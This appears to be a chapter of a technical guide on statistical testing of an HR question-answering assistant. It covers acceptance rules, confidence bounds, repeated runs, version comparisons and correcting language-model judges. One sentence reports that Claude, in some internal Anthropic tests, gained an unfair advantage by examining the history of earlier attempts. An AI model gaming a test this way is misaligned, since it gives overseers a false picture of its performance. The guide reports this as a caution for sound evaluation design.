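In an acceptance rule, the team decides in advance how many answers it will test and how many bad ones it will tolerate. The rule can pass an assistant whose rate of bad answers is above the limit, or fail one whose rate is below it. A false pass exposes employees to at least 200 false promises a month. A false failure delays the launch and may send engineers looking for a fault too rare to be worth the time.

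Requiring 299 clean answers controls only the risk of passing a system whose failure rate is above the limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models (2026)* calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes such a test with a probability of only 0.223. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, a system still fails the test one time in four.

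Allowing a few bad answers makes a good assistant less likely to fail the test, but the test then needs more answers to keep the chance of passing an inadequate assistant at 5%.

| Bad answers allowed | Answers needed | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
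| 12 | about 1,940 | 5% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Which row to choose depends on the assistant's probable failure rate. If development tests suggest a failure rate near 0.1%, the team can mark 473 answers, which takes about 24 hours, and expect the assistant to pass. If the rate is nearer 0.5%, the assistant will probably fail even a 628-answer test, and improving it may be quicker than marking 1,940 answers, which takes about 97 hours.

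A team that has no rule for passing a system can derive one from the confidence interval. *AgentAssay (2026)*, a testing method for AI agents, sets a minimum pass rate and uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to prove a limit on how often an agent below that minimum can pass the test. The personnel team's rule applies the same idea to the failure rate, passing the assistant only if the upper bound on that rate is below 1%.

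The team has to choose a row before marking begins, because extending a test after a bad answer gives the assistant another chance to pass. If the team starts with 299 answers, extends the test to 473 if one is bad, and extends it again to 628 if a second turns up, an assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a 9% chance of passing. Each stage on its own would have a 5% chance of passing it. Discarding every failed test and drawing 299 new questions is worse, because the same assistant then has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

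Checking the bound after every answer has a similar effect. The bound also moves in jumps, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models (2026)* notes as a drawback of Clopper-Pearson intervals. After 299 clean answers the bound is 1.0%, and a bad 300th answer raises it to 1.6%. A team that can stop whenever it likes will tend to stop just before a jump. "Anytime-valid" methods give bounds that hold however often the team checks them, but they generally need more answers than a test of fixed size.

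### Testing for several kinds of failure

The personnel department also worries about wrong denials and might add a rule against revealing a colleague's details. A specialist can check each answer against every rule, so the team doesn't need a new set of answers for each rule. How the team treats the error rates depends on what it wants to claim.

Requiring the assistant to pass a separate test for each kind of failure raises the chance of rejecting an assistant that meets every limit, but not the chance of accepting one that doesn't. An assistant that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But if there are ten kinds of failure, each with a true rate of 0.1% and a limit of 1%, the assistant passes all ten tests only about 5% of the time under the rule of 299 clean answers. With 628 answers and two failures of each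 kind allowed, it passes them all about 77% of the time if the failures occur independently.

As Lonkar warns, ten separate 95% upper bounds do not give 95% confidence that all ten are correct. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the bounds, so that each has a 0.5% chance. The team then needs 528 clean answers to put all ten rates below 1%, compared with the 299 needed for one.

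Third, the team may test several kinds and announce whichever ones met the limit. If ten kinds all have a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one shows no failures in 299 answers is about 40%. Lonkar suggests Holm's method for multiple comparisons, which is less strict than Bonferroni but still keeps the chance of any false claim to 5%. For each kind, the team calculates the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were 1%, then goes through the results from the smallest chance to the largest.

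| Kind of failure | Found in 600 answers | Chance of so few at a true rate of 1% | Must be below (Holm) | Must be below (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's details revealed | 0 | 0.24% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| False promise | 1 | 1.70% | 2.5% | 1.67% |
| Wrong denial | 2 | 6.1% | 5% | 1.67% |

Holm's threshold rises because it divides the 5% among only the kinds that remain. The team can announce that the first two rates are below 1%, though the second would have narrowly missed Bonferroni's threshold. Neither method lets the team make that claim about wrong denials. As with the acceptance rule, the team must list the kinds before it sees the results.

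### Failures and questions outside the sample

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to failures that the markers looked for. If nobody wrote a rule against giving tax advice, finding no false promises in 299 answers puts no bound on the rate of bad tax advice.

The classic Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next answer will show a kind of fault the test has not yet found. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of answers tested. If six kinds of fault each appeared once in 300 answers, the chance is about 6/300, or 2%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities (2026)* takes a related approach and sets an upper limit on how common any single unseen kind could be.

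In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an anytime-valid bound on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. They tested it on records of coding agents, using failures that a language model had identified and the researchers had grouped into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. That figure won't carry over to a personnel assistant, because coding agents can fail in more ways and finer categories make more failures count as new. Still, it suggests that a few hundred answers are too few to rule out new kinds of failure, even when they are enough to bound the rate of one clearly defined fault.

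The bound also applies only to the kind of questions the team sampled. Suppose the survey never reached night-shift staff, who will send 5% of the traffic. A test of 299 answers with no failures puts the failure rate for everyone else below 1%, but the night shift's rate could be anything. If every night-shift answer failed, the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or nearly 6%.

Li and colleagues can correct for a test that has too many or too few questions of some type by giving more weight to failures on the under-represented types. The tester has to know how the mix of questions in the test differs from the mix in use, and the correction can't help with a type of question that the test leaves out. Marking more answers doesn't help either, since even with 2,995 clean answers from the day shift, the worst case for the assistant as a whole would still be above 5%.

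## Repeating runs and comparing versions

The personnel team needs 299 answers without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, but its held-out set has only about 60 authentic questions. Running each question five times would produce 300 answers in an afternoon, but they would provide much less evidence than answers to 300 different questions, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how often a particular question fails and for comparing two versions of the assistant.

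### Two sources of variation

If the team tested the assistant on two different sets of 100 questions, it would probably count different numbers of bad answers. Some of the difference would come from the questions, since one set might contain more awkward ones. The rest would come from the model, whose answer to the same question can change from run to run.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and adds the two sources together. For n questions with m runs each:

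variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ m) ÷ n

The variance between questions measures how much their failure rates differ, and the variance within questions measures how much one question's results change from run to run. Both contribute to the variance of the estimated overall failure rate. Extra runs of the same questions reduce only the within-question contribution, while extra questions reduce both.

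Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and gives an example with no prediction noise. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test won't change those scores, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move either one by about five, so the result doesn't show that the second model is better. Wang criticises published evaluations that take their error bars only from reruns of the same questions, because reruns don't measure data noise.

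Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either right every time or wrong every time, and the variance between questions triples. The average score can also change. The personnel team should test the assistant at the temperature employees will use.

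### What ten runs of 100 questions are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the total number of answers, m is the number of runs per question, and r is the correlation between runs of the same question. If r is 1, each question either always fails or never does, so a second run adds no information. If r is 0, all questions have the same failure rate, so rerunning a question is as informative as running a new one.

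Suppose the team runs 100 questions ten times each and r is 0.5. The effective sample size of the 1,000 answers is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. At three minutes an answer, the specialists would spend 50 hours reviewing them, when they could have got as much information in about nine hours by reviewing one answer to each of 182 different questions. Further runs would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of questions divided by r.

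| Correlation r | Worth of 100 questions run 10 times | Most that 100 questions can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.04 | 735 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports r on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The researchers ran 50 of its questions 64 times each on eight combinations of model and search tool, and r ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 with web search had the lowest r and was right 77% of the time. By the formula, its 3,200 answers were worth about 99 independent ones. The paper also gives a formula that treats every answer as independent, which would put the margin of error on that 77% at 1.5 percentage points. The interval in its results has a margin of 8.5 points, which is consistent with about 99 independent answers.

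Those correlations describe ordinary right and wrong answers. For a fault that affects 1% of answers, such as a false promise, r could be almost anything. If one question in 100 always produces a false promise and the others never do, r is 1. If 20 questions in 100 each produce one in 5% of their runs and the others never do, the failure rate is still 1%, but r is only about 0.04.

If a test produces no bad answers, the team cannot calculate r, the correlation between runs of the same question, and the safe assumption is that r is 1. Under that assumption, 100 questions run ten times each with no bad answers give an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate, the same as a single run, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 different questions would give. If one question in 100 in the traffic always fails, a test that happens to include none of those questions will stay clean however often the team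 reruns it. For the held-out set, five clean runs of 60 questions leave the bound at 4.9%.

When the number of answers is fixed, it is therefore better to spread them over more questions. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 questions run 4 times with 10 questions run 40 times. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test's average and the true one, is 68% smaller with 100 questions. They assume that questions vary five times as much as runs do, a higher ratio than they measured on FRAMES, but the reduction would still be 65% if the two varied equally. A specialist takes as long to mark a rerun as an answer to a new question, so to estimate the failure rate, the team should rerun questions only when it cannot get new ones.

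### Questions that come in groups

Different questions can also fail together, such as when they depend on the same document. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

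To calculate the clustered standard error, the team subtracts the overall average from each result and adds up the differences within each group. It then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. Suppose the team picks 60 policies as its groups, writes five questions about each, and gets five bad answers out of 300.

| Where the bad answers fall | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
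|---|---|---|
| One in each of five policies | 0.74 points | 0.71 points |
| All five in one policy | 0.74 points | 1.65 points |

In the second case, the affected policy's total is 5 − 5 × 0.0167, or 4.92, and its square is 24.2. The other 59 policies add only 0.4, which brings the sum to 24.6. The square root of that is 4.96, and dividing by 300 gives 1.65%. A different choice of 60 policies could easily have missed the faulty one or included two like it.

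The team needs this correction if it chooses policies first and then writes several questions on each, or if it takes several questions from each employee, as the survey does. The ordinary formula holds if the team draws 300 questions independently from real traffic. Several may concern parental leave, but none is in the test because of another. If 85 employees supply 299 questions in the survey and one person's questions have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 239. To get an effective sample size of 299, the team would need roughly 375 questions from such a survey, or one question from each of 299 people.

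*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that handles groups by resampling. The library repeatedly draws whole groups at random and records how much the average varies. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold figure to repeated runs, but it comes from DROP, where several questions share a passage. Neither resampling nor Miller's formula helps when a test finds no failures, because both then give a standard error of zero.

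### When repeated runs are worth their cost

Suppose the assistant makes a false promise about parental leave, and the engineers want to know whether it does so every time. They can usually find out by running the same question ten more times. An assistant that always fails on the question will fail all ten runs, while one that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of passing all ten and almost no chance of failing more than three.

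A failure on every run suggests that a passage is missing or badly cut, since the software usually retrieves the same text each time. A failure on only some runs suggests that the model receives the twelve-month condition but sometimes leaves it out.

The number of runs needed to check a repair depends on how often the question failed before. If it always failed, one acceptable answer is good evidence of a change. If it failed one time in twenty, one acceptable answer is very little evidence, because the system already gave one 95% of the time. The engineers would need 59 runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the question now fails less often than that.

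The runs also have to be independent. Anthropic recommends starting each one from a clean environment, because leftover files and cached data can make runs succeed or fail together. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of earlier attempts. If the personnel assistant stores answers to recent questions, all 59 runs may return the same stored answer.

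Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested the safety of four models with a method of repeated runs called APST for short. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark, AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy. One stage ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. The next ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A language model marked the answers. An answer failed if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request.

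| Results at temperature zero | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 3 runs per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 runs per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Failure rate, harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Broadwater concludes that a few runs per prompt can hide large differences in reliability. But the extra runs can't explain why models with nearly perfect scores failed so often. If a prompt's chance of failing stays the same, 100 runs measure the average failure rate more precisely than three but do not raise it. Part of the gap comes from the scoring scale, which gives half credit to an answer that hedges without refusing. But on that scale, Gemma's 9,000 answers would average about 0.88, far below 0.978. The two stages probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in the marking.

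The extra runs revealed more prompts that fail occasionally. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower under repeated sampling than after three runs. Broadwater also found that going beyond 20 to 50 runs per prompt did little to improve the estimates. That range is sensible for investigating a suspect question, although 50 runs have only a 22% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 200 runs.

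### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents and introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task that succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the assistant gives nine acceptable answers to a question in ten runs, its pass^3 on that question is C(9, 3) ÷ C(10, 3) = 84 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

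A common shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise the average success rate to the power k, so a 75% success rate gives a pass^3 of about 42%. As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, this holds only if the runs are independent. Over a whole set of tasks, the estimate can be badly wrong because some tasks are much easier than others. In Yao and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on 2% of them, but the measured figure was about 25%.

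Consistency was also poor in a test closer to a RAG system. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks that depended on 698 documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks in a single run, and none completed more than 13.4% in all four of its runs. Models have improved since, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists a top score of 51.3%.

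The table compares three versions of the personnel assistant, each of which gives bad answers 1% of the time. It assumes that employees ask every question equally often.

| How the failures are distributed | pass^1 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| One question in 100 always fails | 99% | 99% |
| 20 questions in 100 fail one time in twenty | 99% | 92% |
| Every question fails one time in 100 | 99% | 90% |

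All three versions make 200 false promises a month, so a good pass^10 score is no reason to release the assistant. Pass^10 shows how widely the failures are spread across questions. In the first version, an engineer can remove all the failures by fixing the answer to one question.

### How many answers it takes to compare versions

Suppose an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions and cuts its failure rate from 2% to 1%. That would prevent 200 false promises a month, but a test of ordinary size would probably not detect the improvement.

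The number of answers needed depends on two risks. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the usual choice is 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and the usual choice is 80%. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of answers per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

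The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Failure rate falls from | To | Independent answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Marking 2,300 answers from each of the two versions would take the specialists about 230 hours. With 300 answers from each version, the team would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the improvement.

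### McNemar's test

A better design gives both versions the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version passes and the other fails. If the old version fails 6 of 300 questions, the new one fails 3, and 2 questions are failed by both, the test uses only 5 questions, 4 that only the old version failed and 1 that only the new version failed.

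| | New version acceptable | New version bad |
|---|---|---|
| Old version acceptable | 293 | 1 |
| Old version bad | 4 | 2 |

The 295 questions with matching results don't show which version is better. Of the other five, the new version did better on four and the old version on one. If the versions were equally good, each of these five results would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least four heads in five tosses is 6/32, and the chance of at least four tails is the same. Equally good versions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven 12/32 of the time, which gives an exact p-value of 0.375.

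That doesn't show that the versions are equally good. With five differing questions, the test could not have reached the 5% level, because even a five-to-none split has a p-value of 0.0625. To reach that level, the team needs at least six differing questions, all favouring the same version. Chandrahas's library uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 questions differ and an approximation otherwise.

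If the failures overlap to the same extent in a larger test, about 1,300 shared questions would give 80% power to detect the fall from 2% to 1%. Both versions would answer every question, making 2,600 answers, compared with 4,600 when each version has its own questions.

Repeated runs can help more in comparing two versions than in estimating a single rate. Similar versions tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out when both versions are tested on the same set. The remaining variation is mostly between runs, and averaging reduces it. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them. If two models are tested on separate samples of problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Testing both on the same problems reduces this to 8 points, and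 averaging many runs on each problem reduces it further, to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the reduction may be smaller for failures as rare as false promises.

When the team runs each question several times, it should calculate each version's share of bad answers to each question and take the difference, rather than enter each run in McNemar's table as a separate question. A permutation test then randomly swaps the two versions' results within each question, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

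Each additional version also adds comparisons, which raises the chance of a false finding. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to distinguish from chance. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas could not use one because results for individual questions were not public.

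### What a regression set can show

A regression set holds items that once produced failures, and the team reruns them after every change. For example, if the assistant once wrongly promised new employees paid parental leave and the engineers fixed the error, the team can rerun that question to check whether the error has come back. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on such sets, so a drop is a sign that something has broken. It also adds items from its harder tests once an agent passes them reliably.

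A regression set cannot measure the assistant's overall failure rate, because it contains only items the assistant once failed and so doesn't represent what employees ask. If the assistant passes all 40, the team knows that those old faults did not reappear in that run, but the assistant may still have faults the team hasn't found.

Questions that fail only occasionally can also make a useless repair look successful. In the version where 20 questions in 100 fail one time in twenty, one run of 300 questions produces about three failures. The team adds these to its regression set, edits the assistant's instructions and runs them again. Even if the edit did nothing, all three have an 86% chance of passing together. About 57 other questions in the test have the same fault but happened to pass the first time.

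The engineers should run a failing item about 20 times before they change anything, and the same number of times afterwards. They should compare the results for each item separately, because an average can stay the same while one item improves and another gets worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) raises this objection to pass^k and uses paired tests over repeated runs to find which tasks have changed.

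False alarms are common too. If each of 40 items fails in 1% of runs, about a third of reruns of the full set will have at least one failure even when the assistant hasn't changed. It is worth rerunning the failed item on both versions before undoing an edit.

### Repeated looks and tuning on the same items

Repeated checks make a comparison less reliable, just as they do an acceptance test. Suppose two versions are equally good, and the specialists test for a difference at up to five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. They will report a difference about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

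Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 2% and their failures are unrelated, there is an 80% chance that at least one will show three or fewer bad answers in 300, a measured failure rate of 1% or less. The effect is smaller when versions are tested on the same questions, because they tend to fail together, but the best version's measured failure rate will still usually be too low.

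Fixing individual failures makes the estimate even less reliable. If 6 of 300 answers are bad and the developers write an instruction to prevent each one, the next run may have no bad answers. That result would not support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, because the developers have changed the assistant to suit these particular questions.

Test items can also end up in the system by accident. The organisers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 after finding test examples in its demonstration file. The personnel team could make the same mistake by copying a few good test questions and their reference answers into the assistant's instructions as examples.

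When a release candidate fails on the held-out set, the developers should read the bad answers to learn what to repair. The team can then add the failed items to the regression set, but it can't reuse the remaining items for the next final estimate, because the assistant is already known to pass them. The next candidate needs a new sample of questions.

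## Grading answers when bad ones are scarce

At three minutes an answer, the specialists would need 500 hours to mark 10,000 answers from a pilot. A language-model judge can mark them in an afternoon, but when bad answers are rare, its mistakes can outnumber them.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pilot answers contain a false promise, a true failure rate of 1%. The judge flags 80% of the bad answers (its catch rate) and 3% of the acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate).

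| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.8% of the answers, nearly four times the true failure rate, and almost four in five of its flags are wrong. A team that relied on the raw figure would report 754 false promises a month instead of 200.

Real judges can be better or much worse than this one. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs from high schools. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge caught 93% of the hallucinations that people had labelled in 138 answers to programming requests, and 89% of its flags were correct. The 89% depends on how common hallucinations were, and about a third of the answers contained them. If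 only 1% of answers were bad, only about 15% of the flags from a judge with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would be correct.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's two rates, it can work back from the flagged share to the failure rate. Flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and from acceptable answers that set off a false alarm:

flagged share = catch rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

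Solving for the failure rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the pilot, this is (3.77% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or 0.77% ÷ 77%, which is exactly 1%.

However, the team has to estimate these two rates from a calibration set, which consists of answers that people have marked. Suppose the specialists mark 200 answers as acceptable and the judge flags 6 of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 3%, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200), or 1.2 percentage points. This standard error is larger than the failure rate the team is trying to measure.

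The table shows how the corrected rate changes if the team gets slightly more or fewer false alarms by chance. It assumes the team's estimate of the catch rate is exactly right.

| False alarms in 200 acceptable answers | Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 3% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 4% | −0.3% |

There is about a one-in-four chance of eight or more false alarms, which would make the corrected failure rate negative. To reduce that rate's standard error to a quarter of a percentage point, the specialists would have to mark about 7,700 acceptable answers, which would take 385 hours. They could get the same precision without a judge by marking 1,600 ordinary answers in 80 hours.

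Published studies have had the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to count similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers, with a judge whose false-alarm rate was 3.2%. Whenever the raw share fell below 3.2%, the researchers set the corrected figure to zero. This was sensible for their purpose, but a personnel department that read "0%" might overlook a hundred false promises.

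### Lee and colleagues' interval

A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, provide one. Write s for the flagged share, θ for the failure rate, C for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate. If the judge marks n answers and people mark a acceptable answers and b bad ones to calibrate it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

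[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F)/a + θ² × C(1 − C)/b] ÷ (C − F)²

The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the judged answers, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. The interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, after some small adjustments. For example, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each group of calibration answers, so that a judge with a perfect record on a small sample doesn't appear infallible.

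Suppose the team has 200 acceptable answers, of which the judge flagged 6, and 50 bad ones, of which it caught 40. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so having the judge mark another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval. If the specialists had marked 250 ordinary answers instead and found 3 bad, the exact interval would run from 0.2% to 3.5%.

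The interval is wide but seems reliable. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. They tested failure rates in steps of five percentage points, so the closest to the personnel team's case were 0% and 5%.

Anyone who uses Lee and colleagues' formula or code should check which answers each term refers to. They estimate accuracy, so their "sensitivity" is the share of *correct* answers that the judge passes, which is 97% in the pilot. Their "specificity" is what this reference calls the catch rate, 80%. If the team swapped these two values, then with the judge passing 96.2% of answers, the formula would give an accuracy of 121%. The published code caps this at 100%, so the team would see a perfect score and no error message.

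### Dividing human marks between good and bad answers

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of calibration marks. In the terms used here, their rule is:

bad answers ÷ acceptable answers ≈ (flagged share ÷ unflagged share) × √(miss rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The miss rate is the share of bad answers that the judge does not flag. For the pilot, the rule gives 0.039 × √(20% ÷ 3%), or about 0.10. A team with 200 marks should therefore use about 182 on acceptable answers and 18 on bad ones. This lowers the standard error of the corrected rate to 1.6 points, from 2.2 with an even split.

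Few of the marks go to bad answers, even though those are the ones that matter, because an error in the catch rate affects only the 1% of answers that are bad, while an error in the false-alarm rate affects the other 99%. The rule sets the number of bad answers higher than the pilot needs, because it uses the flagged share, which is nearly four times too high, in place of the unknown failure rate. This reduces precision only slightly.

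The team doesn't know the judge's rates when it starts, so Lee and colleagues suggest first marking about ten answers of each type to get rough estimates. Finding even 18 bad answers would mean reading about 1,800 ordinary ones, so the team would have to take some bad answers from weaker versions of the assistant. A weaker version may make cruder promises that are easier to catch, which would make the judge look better than it is.

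### When a judge is better than marking by hand

People who mark answers to calibrate the judge could instead mark answers for the evaluation directly. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of the same number of human marks, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers and is equally accurate on good and bad ones. When half the answers are bad, using the marks to calibrate the judge gives the more precise estimate if the judge is at least 85% accurate. The judge has to be at least 93% accurate when 10% of answers are bad, and at least 99% accurate when 1% are bad.

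*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition that lets the two error rates differ. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge with an 80% catch rate helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. The pilot's judge has a false-alarm rate of 3%, far above that limit. Calibrating it with 100 human marks gives about as much information as having people mark 19 ordinary answers.

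Feng and colleagues also turn the correction into a release test. The assistant passes if the share of answers the judge flags is low enough to rule out a failure rate above the limit, after allowing for uncertainty about the judge. With a limit of 1% and the calibration set described above, that share would have to be below about 1.8%. Even an assistant that never made a false promise would fail, because the judge would wrongly flag 3% of its answers. The researchers caution that their method relies on bell-curve approximations, which may lose precision when failures are rare.

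### Prediction-powered inference

Another family of methods doesn't need the judge's two error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions and makes no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong.

For the pilot, the specialists would mark a random 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and the judge would mark all 10,000. Suppose the specialists find 10 bad answers and the judge flags 38 of the same 1,000, 8 of them bad and 30 acceptable. The judge has overcounted by 28 in 1,000, or 2.8 percentage points. The team subtracts this from the 3.8% that the judge flagged among the other 9,000 answers and estimates that about 1% of those are bad.

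The answer is right on average, but at this failure rate the method is less precise than ignoring the judge. The subtraction brings in the random variation of all the false alarms. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

failure rate = bad share in human-marked answers + λ × (flagged share in the other answers − flagged share in human-marked answers)

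If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, the judge has no influence. The software sets λ to minimize the variance, which makes λ about 0.19 for the pilot.

| Method, with 1,000 human marks | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.59 points |
| Human marks alone | 0.31 points |
| PPI++ | 0.29 points |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using a judge reduces the number of human marks needed by about R², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For this judge R² is 16%, so about 840 human marks would be enough instead of 1,000. That saves the specialists eight hours, less the time it takes to build and maintain the judge.

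PPI++ can also fail without warning when bad answers are scarce. A random sample of 250 answers has an 8% chance of containing no bad ones. In that case λ, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are all 0, the same false certainty that the plus-or-minus formula gives after a test with no failures. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model to choose which cases people should label, reports intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

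### Where the methods disagree

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour PPI++. They prove that in large samples even the original prediction-powered method has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and two equivalent methods were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful on a scale of 0 to 100. Their simulations used rates between 10% and 90%, so they did not test rates as low as that of false promises.

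Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan-Gladen is less precise but prefer it because it works even when the calibration set has an unusual share of bad answers. In the earlier calibration set, people marked 50 of the 250 answers as bad and the judge flagged 46, an undercount of 1.6 points. Prediction-powered inference would therefore raise the pilot's 3.8% to 5.4%, when the true rate is 1%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, because it uses the judge's rates on good and bad answers separately.

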